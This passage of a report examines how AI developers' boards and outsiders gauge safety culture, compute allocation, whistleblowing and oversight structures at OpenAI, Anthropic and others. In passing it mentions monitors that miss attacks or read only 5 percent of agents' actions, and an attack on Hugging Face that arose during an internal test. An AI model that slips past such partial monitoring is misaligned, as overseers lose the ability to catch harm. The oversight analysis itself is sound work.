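xAI is far ahead of OpenAI on the first measure but far behind on the second. The main reason seems to be that the two groups read different documents. OpenAI's framework mentions a whistleblowing policy, but the company's promise not to retaliate is in a separate policy that only the institute took into account. xAI does promise protection in its framework, but the institute could not find the details it wanted, and xAI did not answer the institute's 2026 questionnaire. The two groups also looked at different periods, so some of the gap may reflect real changes.

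None of these figures measures what people at the three companies think. An investor who wants to know that would do better to use the ratings to decide what to ask. For instance, if a company has promised anonymous reporting, she could ask how many people used it last year.

The governance grade is even less of a measure of culture. It combines a company's legal structure, two indicators for its whistleblowing policy and one for its reporting culture, and each reviewer decided how to weight them. Google DeepMind got a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba a D−, while xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute says it may undervalue safety culture because it focuses on practices it can document.

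For reporting culture, the institute did look at companies' actions as well as their written policies, and the reviewers found some large gaps between the two. Meta's policy scored 4.7 out of ten, not far behind the leaders. But Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement (a promise not to criticise the company) against a former director of public policy who wrote a critical memoir. An arbitrator barred her from promoting the book, and she faces a fine of $50,000 for each breach.

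This is real behaviour, so in one respect it is better evidence than a policy. But it concerns a social media executive, so it may be weak evidence of whether someone who trains Meta's models could report a dangerous result. Google's entry likewise includes a sales employee in Britain who said the company had retaliated against her for reporting a manager. Google denied it, and a judge dismissed her claims. A more relevant case in the same entry is that of an AI engineer at DeepMind who says Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military work for Israel. Google disputes his account.

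Counting public reports of whistleblowing and retaliation would favour small and secretive companies. Google has many times more employees than Mistral, and reporters pay far more attention to it. The institute found no such reports about Mistral, DeepSeek or Z.ai. Some of its reviewers gave the companies a little credit for this, while others thought there was not much to evaluate. The second view seems at least partly right, because a company where nobody dares to complain would look the same from outside.

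### Departures, contracts and open letters

Outsiders also watch what employees do. A safety researcher who resigns or signs a letter gives up something or takes a risk, so the act is harder to fake than a survey answer, though it can still be difficult to interpret.

| What outsiders see | Worrying explanation | More reassuring explanation | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety researcher resigns and criticises the company | Managers ignored her warnings | Managers considered her warnings and disagreed, and she felt free to say so publicly | Her earlier reports and the replies |
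| The company dissolves a safety team | Safety lost an argument about resources | Its members now work inside the teams whose models they used to check | Where the people and the compute are a year later |
| Contracts restrict what staff may say | The company is buying silence | The terms protect trade secrets and exempt safety concerns | The exact wording, and whether the company has enforced it |
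| Many employees sign an open letter | They have given up on internal channels | They do not expect to be punished for signing | What later happens to the signatories |

OpenAI's decision to dissolve its Superalignment team fits better with safety work being a low priority than with a plan to spread the team's researchers around the company. Leike had publicly complained about a lack of compute, and Kahn's sources said the team's requests for it were repeatedly refused. Without those accounts, outsiders would have had only the reorganisation, which is weak evidence on its own.

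A few resignations from a safety team may be due to chance. If 10 percent of a company's staff leave in an ordinary year, a team of 20 will lose two people on average and has about a 13 percent chance of losing at least four. In a company with ten such teams, there is roughly a three-in-four chance each year that at least one team loses four or more people by chance alone, which a journalist could report as an exodus. The reasons people give for leaving are therefore more informative than a single team's numbers, especially if several people who left at different times describe the same problem.

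David Robinson criticized OpenAI publicly after he had left, which does not show whether his former colleagues could say the same thing in a meeting. The case of the three researchers who said OpenAI had fired them is more worrying, because it may discourage their colleagues from speaking up, whatever the company's reasons were.

Employees' contracts affect how much others hear about their safety concerns. OpenAI's terms for departing staff caused a public dispute in 2024, partly because they allowed the company to take back equity. In 2026 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its confidentiality clauses could limit some public statements but did not restrict reports to regulators or within the company. It said it no longer had non-disparagement clauses, except where it and an employee had agreed not to criticise each other. In July 2024 Anthropic renounced non-disparagement clauses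 in its severance agreements.

A company that drops these terms may face more public criticism because former employees can now speak. Its culture would then look worse in the news just as it became more open. The institute lists few public leaks as part of best practice, reasoning that a healthy company solves problems internally. That is plausible, but strict contracts and frightened staff also lead to few leaks, so reviewers using this indicator could favor the wrong company unless they also examine the contracts.

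The employees' summer 2026 open letter on pacing AI development is ambiguous in the same way. It addressed the American government and concerned the whole industry, so a signatory might fully trust her own managers and still worry about competitors. But it also suggests that many of the people closest to the technology thought their companies could not or would not slow down on their own.

Comparing companies by how many employees signed would be a mistake. If 300 of 3,000 employees signed at one developer and 30 of 3,000 at another, the second may have had fewer worried employees or more who were afraid to sign. Outsiders could learn more by checking a year later how many signatories had left, compared with colleagues in similar jobs who did not sign. If 20 percent of the signatories had left but only 10 percent of the others, one possible explanation is retaliation, and another is that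 people worried enough to sign were already more likely to leave. Somebody would have to ask the people who left to find out which.

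## What boards are told, and who checks it

Directors can ask for internal records, while outsiders have to look for clues in resignations and open letters. But directors seldom have time to read many records, so they rely mostly on summaries that several people have shaped.

### How a figure changes on its way to the board

Suppose a developer uses 1,000 units of compute in a quarter, 400 of them for research. Engineers label the purpose of each job they run on the company's chips. By their labels, 24 units went to safety work alone and 16 to work that served both safety and capability. The table shows the safety share at each step from these labels to the board.

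| Who handles the figure | What they decide | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Label 24 units as safety only and 16 as both | 2.4% of all compute |
| An analyst | Counts the mixed jobs as safety work | 4% of all compute |
| The finance team | Divides by research compute instead of all compute | 10% of research compute |
| The head of research | Reports only the last month, when a large safety experiment was running | 12% of research compute |
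| The chief executive's office | Shortens the label to fit the slide | "12% on safety" |

Nobody has lied, and each choice is defensible, but the directors see a figure five times as large as the strictest count would give. The engineers' labels may also be wrong, because if safety jobs get priority when chips are scarce, people will look for ways to classify their experiments as safety work.

Bad news tends to get milder as managers pass it up to the board. Suppose an evaluator writes that a monitor missed 12 of 40 attacks. Her manager writes that monitoring "needs further work", and the head of safety tells the board that testing is complete and improvements are under way. The directors can't tell from this that the monitor missed almost a third of the attacks. A board should therefore sometimes hear directly from the evaluator, without her managers in the room.

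To check the safety share, an auditor can recalculate the slide's 12 percent from the original records and find out which choices produced it. She can also pick jobs at random from the records and check that each was categorized correctly. If 10 percent of the jobs labeled as safety are something else, a random sample of 50 of them is almost certain to include at least one mislabeled job. But one mislabeled training run can use more compute than a thousand small experiments, so she should also check all the largest jobs.

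### Three lines of defence

Banks and many other large companies divide responsibility for risk among three groups, called the three lines of defence. The people who run a risky activity are responsible for managing its risks. Separate risk staff set limits and monitor whether those people keep to them. Internal auditors then check the work of both groups and report to the board.

At an AI developer, the first line includes the team that trains a model and the engineers who build its sandbox, even if the company counts those engineers as safety staff. The second line includes the people who decide whether the sandbox is good enough. If the same engineers build the sandbox and judge it, the company has only one line for that work, however many people it employs.

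Having the training team, the risk staff and the auditors all check for errors works only if each group examines the evidence separately. Suppose each group misses one serious error in five. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same error only once in 125 cases. But if the risk staff and the auditors only read the training team's report, they will miss everything it leaves out, and the company will still overlook one error in five.

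Pay and promotion also affect independence. An internal auditor whose bonus depends on the chief executive has a reason to go easy on that executive's favourite project. It helps if a board committee appoints the head of internal audit, sets their pay and chooses the outside auditors.

### The directors' duty to find out

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose law gives directors a duty of oversight. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting the company's most serious risks to the board, and they must not ignore the warnings it produces.

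In 2021 a Delaware court let shareholders pursue a claim of this kind against Boeing's directors, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the full board did not discuss it regularly. The court did not decide whether the directors were liable. Shareholders of an AI developer could similarly argue that the safety of its models is too central to the business for directors to leave it to management.

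The duty is fairly easy to meet because it mainly concerns whether directors made an honest effort. A board that discusses the misleading 12 percent figure every quarter has a reporting system. The law therefore gives directors a strong reason to put safety on the agenda, but much less reason to check the figures they are given.

Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must also balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company created its Long-Term Benefit Trust because, as it has acknowledged, this legal form only permits directors to weigh the public's interests and does not make them directly accountable to the public.

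### What the EU Code asks of a board

The EU's Code of Practice is more specific about what a board should oversee. It is voluntary, and companies can show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could begin enforcing the Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code's safety chapter may influence what people expect of developers elsewhere.

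Commitment 8 of that chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has three parts. Measure 8.1 covers responsibility for the gravest risks, which the Code calls systemic. Signatories promise to define four responsibilities, and they can generally satisfy the measure by assigning them as shown in the table. Smaller companies have simpler options.

| Responsibility | Who holds it |
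|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership of the risk | Executives who run research or products, and the managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products |
| Assurance | Someone such as the head of internal audit, with help from internal auditors and, as appropriate, outsiders |

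These are the three lines of defence with a board committee above them. The separation in the third row could matter a great deal, because an executive who has promised a product by June shouldn't also monitor whether it is safe to release then.

Measure 8.2 requires management to give the people with these responsibilities staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge, and requires the board to oversee how it does so. The resources must be "appropriate" for the risks, which the Code defines as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose". The Code sets no percentage, so somebody has to work out what a company's risks require before judging whether a given share of compute, such as 2 or 20 percent, is enough.

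Before selling a model, a company must send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report describing the access and other resources it gave its internal evaluators. It must also provide this information for outside evaluators or have them send it directly. This may be more useful than knowing the share of a company's total resources that goes to safety, because the office can compare the evaluators' resources with the tests they had to run on that model.

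Measure 8.3 asks companies to promote a healthy risk culture, and gives seven examples of what would indicate one:

- leaders set the tone, for instance by clearly explaining the company's safety framework to staff;
- staff can communicate clearly about decisions on systemic risk and challenge them;
- people who assess risks have the incentives and independence to be unbiased and to discourage excessive risk-taking;
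- anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework;
- staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on their reports;
- the company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes the policy easy to find;
- the company does not retaliate in any way against someone who publishes information about systemic risks, or gives it to the authorities, with reasonable grounds to believe it is true.

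A company could demonstrate the sixth indicator with one email a year. The fifth is much harder to fake, because an assessor can follow individual reports and see what happened to them. The Code sets no passing score for the survey and lets companies choose which indicators to use. A board that took the measure seriously would ask for all seven and look most closely at the ones that depend on what people did.

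### State laws and the White House accord

California law already determines some of what directors see. Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to let employees report catastrophic dangers anonymously and to give each person who makes a report monthly updates on the company's response. The company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but may withhold a report from a director accused in it. The law also protects whistleblowers from retaliation, but it does not require an outside audit.

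Some deadlines for reporting incidents to the authorities are shorter than the gap between board meetings. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. Companies that sign the EU Code promise an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If a board meets once a quarter and incidents happen at random, an incident will wait about 45 days on average for the next meeting. Unless the company has a rule for informing directors between meetings, they could learn of an incident weeks after the authorities did.

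Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary pact at the White House in September 2026 that gives boards a larger role. Each company agreed to four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that its controls work, and bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator. It will also appoint an independent board committee to receive reports from the other three layers and make sure problems are fixed.

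Under the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor has to find out only whether the controls are "operating as intended". Suppose a company intends its monitor to read 5 percent of its agents' actions, and it does. An auditor could truthfully report that the monitor operates as intended, although 95 percent of the actions go unread. The board committee would need to ask separately whether 5 percent is enough.

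The accord also lets the companies choose their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method, though the companies say they will meet regularly to agree on standards. Until they agree, two companies could both announce successful audits after very different amounts of checking.

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for months and can see how it produces its records, whereas an ordinary auditor only visits and asks for them. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's filing to mean that Anthropic stands by that commitment, but that the rest of Amodei's plan for slowing AI development depends on the whole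 industry.

An evaluator embedded at OpenAI in June 2026 could have asked why the test was still running after the security alert. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research arrived only after the attack on Hugging Face.

But an evaluator who spends a year with a team may come to like its members and share their assumptions, and may also need the company's permission to return. The EU Code counts outsiders as independent only if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. An evaluator whose organisation gets half its income from one developer would have trouble meeting that standard. Rotating evaluators, paying them from a common fund and letting them report directly to the board committee would all help.

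### Who can overrule safety advice

A board that receives an accurate warning may still be unable to stop a launch, or may not be expected to. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that a Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the committee, which is part of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release even if it meets the company's own thresholds.

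The foundation can also appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, although many of its own directors sit on that company's board. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, whom the foundation appointed in September 2026, also sits on its board but attends the commercial board's meetings only as a non-voting observer. The foundation therefore has at least two directors who are not also responsible for the company's commercial success.

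The committee's power is clearest when a model is about to be released. But the attack on Hugging Face happened during an internal test, so to act in time the committee would have needed to hear about the June alert rather than wait for a release decision.

OpenAI's history is also a reason to be cautious about relying on a board's formal powers. Its board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned four days later after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust had prompted the dismissal, not concern about AI safety. Still, directors who want to block a launch will remember that OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive but could not make the dismissal last.

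At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on a Risk Report. However, Sharma (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add relatively little to the risks other developers already create. In other cases, it is less clear what the board decides. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had not seen any explicit requirement that the board rule on whether to release a dangerous model.

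The trust influences these decisions mainly by appointing directors. It can elect and remove four of the seven, but NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the filing gives it no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, so the trustees would need directors who agreed to remove him. The seven founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

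Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. The trust's newest member is a physical scientist, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). A physical scientist may be very good at spotting a weak argument, but would still depend on others to learn what Anthropic's staff had been arguing about.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, names the committee's two members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an Anthropic executive, which is a good start. But two people, one of whom runs another large company, can't check much themselves, so their oversight depends heavily on whether they have auditors who answer to them.

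The committee that nominates directors is less independent. Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from the usual rule that this committee should consist of independent directors, because the trust controls a majority of the board. The company has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. She also chairs the board and is the chief executive's sister.

Outside shareholders would find it hard to make the trust do its job. Sharma explains that they can enforce its terms in court only if they hold at least 10 percent of a defined group of voting shares, have held them for a year and keep them throughout the case. After Anthropic's listing, a tenth of the whole company was worth around 130 billion dollars. The threshold is lower than that because some shares carry no votes, but very few investors could meet it. Outside shareholders may have other remedies, but they depend mainly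 on the trustees, the company and its founders to enforce the trust.

Sharma would test any company's arrangements by asking who can impose a pause, who can override it and what happens to a manager who ignores it. He wants whoever overrides a pause to record the reasons before the release, so that the chief executive can't go ahead and explain later. He also suggests that the finance chief work out the cost of a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch.

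Anthropic could probably afford a 90-day delay. Mowshowitz reports that the company had 131 billion dollars on hand and took in 16.8 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If a delay cost it 25 percent of that quarter's revenue, it would lose about 4.2 billion dollars, or 3 percent of its cash. It has also committed to spending roughly 800 billion dollars on compute, and would have to keep paying those bills during a long pause. But a director should be sceptical of anyone who claimed that the company could not survive a single 90-day delay.

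Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams are parts of much larger companies, whose boards also oversee advertising, privacy and competition cases. By signing the White House accord, Google and Meta each promised to make an independent board committee responsible for its AI controls. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and controls most of the shareholder votes, so committee members who opposed him could lose their seats at the next election of directors even if they were right about the danger.

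### A one-page board report

A useful report must be short enough for directors to read and detailed enough for an auditor to check. The report below is for an invented developer. The previous quarter is the one used in the example at the start, but this report counts only work done purely for safety. Survey scores are out of 5.

| | Last quarter | This quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Safety share of research compute | 6.0% (24 of 400 units) | 6.7% (30 of 450 units) |
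| Safety share of all compute | 2.4% (24 of 1,000 units) | 2.0% (30 of 1,500 units) |
| Compute requests from safety teams that the company refused | 20% (6 of 30 units) | 40% (20 of 50 units) |
| Serious findings open for under 30 days / 30 to 90 days / over 90 days | 7 / 4 / 1 | 6 / 5 / 3 |
| Days that evaluators had to test the latest model | 12 | 7 |
| "I could oppose a release without harming my career": whole company | 4.1 | 4.1 |
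| The same statement: evaluation team | 3.6 (18 of 20 answered) | 2.6 (13 of 20 answered) |
| Safety concerns raised / resolved by the end of the quarter | 24 / 20 | 9 / 9 |

The next table could go on the back of the page. The definitions should stay the same from quarter to quarter unless the board agrees to change them.

| Measure and definition | Independent source | How someone could game it | Decision it should prompt |
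|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety share:** compute for jobs with only a safety purpose, divided by research compute and by all compute | Chip logs, and bills from cloud providers | Relabel jobs, or move capability work to a partner | Whether safety resources should grow with the company |
| **Requests refused:** compute that safety teams asked for in writing and did not get, divided by all they asked for | The request system, and interviews with the teams | Discourage people from asking, or approve requests too late to be useful | Whether to overrule the allocation or delay the launch that needs the work |
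| **Open findings:** serious problems that nobody has fixed, by days since the first report | Testers' original reports, including those from outside | Downgrade a finding, or close it and reopen it with a new date | Whether to set a deadline or stop using the affected system |
| **Evaluation time:** days from when evaluators receive the final model to the release decision | File records, and outside evaluators who tested the same model | Give evaluators an early version and change it later | Whether to postpone the release |
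| **Survey by team:** average answer, with the number of people who replied | The outside firm that holds the answers, and people who have left | Coach staff, or merge an unhappy team with a happy one | Whether to send someone independent to talk to the team |
| **Concerns:** written safety concerns, and those that received a reasoned reply and any action it promised | A sample of the people who raised them | Discourage reports, or mark them resolved without doing anything | Whether to investigate a manager or reopen a decision |

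Safety compute grew by 25 percent while total compute grew by 50 percent, with most of the total growth outside research. A director who read only the first line of the report would see a modest improvement. If the extra compute went to serving customers, the company probably has more usage to monitor, so the director should ask whether its monitoring grew too.

Safety teams received six more units than last quarter but were refused another 20 they had asked for. They may have padded their requests because they expected refusals, or they may have a real need that nobody planned for. She could ask how often capability teams got what they requested, and what work the 20 units were for.

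The three oldest findings are easier to judge. A quarter is about 90 days, so all three must also have been open when the board last met. The important question is why nobody has fixed them, as it was in earlier cases where companies found a danger and left it alone. The shorter testing time may have an innocent explanation, such as better tools, but the evaluators should be the ones to give it.

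The last three lines are the most worrying when read together. Staff raised nine concerns, down from 24 the quarter before, and in the same quarter the evaluation team became more afraid to oppose a release. The company resolved all nine, compared with 20 of the 24, so management could present the resolution rate as having improved from 83 to 100 percent. Seven members of the evaluation team did not answer the survey, but even if all seven had given the most favourable answer, the team's average would have been about 3.4, still below last quarter's score.

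A sensible board would speak to the evaluation team without its managers and set a date for fixing the old findings. Until it understood what had happened, it would also require at least 12 days of testing for the next model. It could do all this without knowing the right safety share.

It would be better still for the board to agree on some responses in advance. For example, it could decide that any serious finding open for more than 90 days blocks the next release unless the committee votes otherwise. If directors wait to decide until a week before a launch, they will find it much easier to accept that the finding is a special case.

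### What to publish and what to keep confidential

The EU Code requires companies that sign it to disclose more to regulators than to the public. They must send the AI Office their Model Reports without redactions, unless national security law requires redactions. The office may give a company acting in good faith up to 15 extra business days if the company first sends an interim report. Companies have to publish only a summary, and only where the public needs one to assess or reduce the risks. They can remove details from it that would weaken a safeguard or reveal commercial secrets.

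There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. If the developer above published its three oldest findings in full, it might show attackers how to get past its safeguards. Publishing a survey score for a team of 20 would add to the pressure on its members to give favorable answers. They may be franker if their answers go only to a board committee and an outside assessor.

Confidential reports help only if the people who receive them have time to check them. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and they expected the rules to cover only about five to 15 companies. They worried that many more companies would soon cross the legal threshold. A unit of 100 would have ten people for each of ten companies, but if there were 200 companies, each person would have to watch two, and a misleading report could easily go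 unread.

Publication lets many more people look for mistakes, including employees who know how the company produced a figure. It also lets investors and customers compare developers, provided the developers count in the same way. A listed company can also face lawsuits if it materially misleads investors, so its lawyers and directors would give more attention to a safety share in a stock-market filing than to the same number in a blog post. Dean and Larsen expect a similar effect for compute reports that carry legal liability.

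So far, a stock-market listing has produced more warnings than measurements. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors new models could develop so quickly that it might not have enough time to evaluate and safeguard them. That is unusually frank for a company selling shares, but investors would still need to know how many days the evaluators had for each of the last three models, and whether that number is falling.

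A developer could publish that number without helping an attacker. It could also publish both safety shares with the amounts behind them, the percentage of safety requests it refused, and the number and age of its open findings without describing them. The descriptions of those findings and the survey results for each team would go to the board committee, the regulator and an outside auditor. The auditor could then state publicly whether the company had followed its own definitions and whether anyone had blocked the auditor's access to the records.
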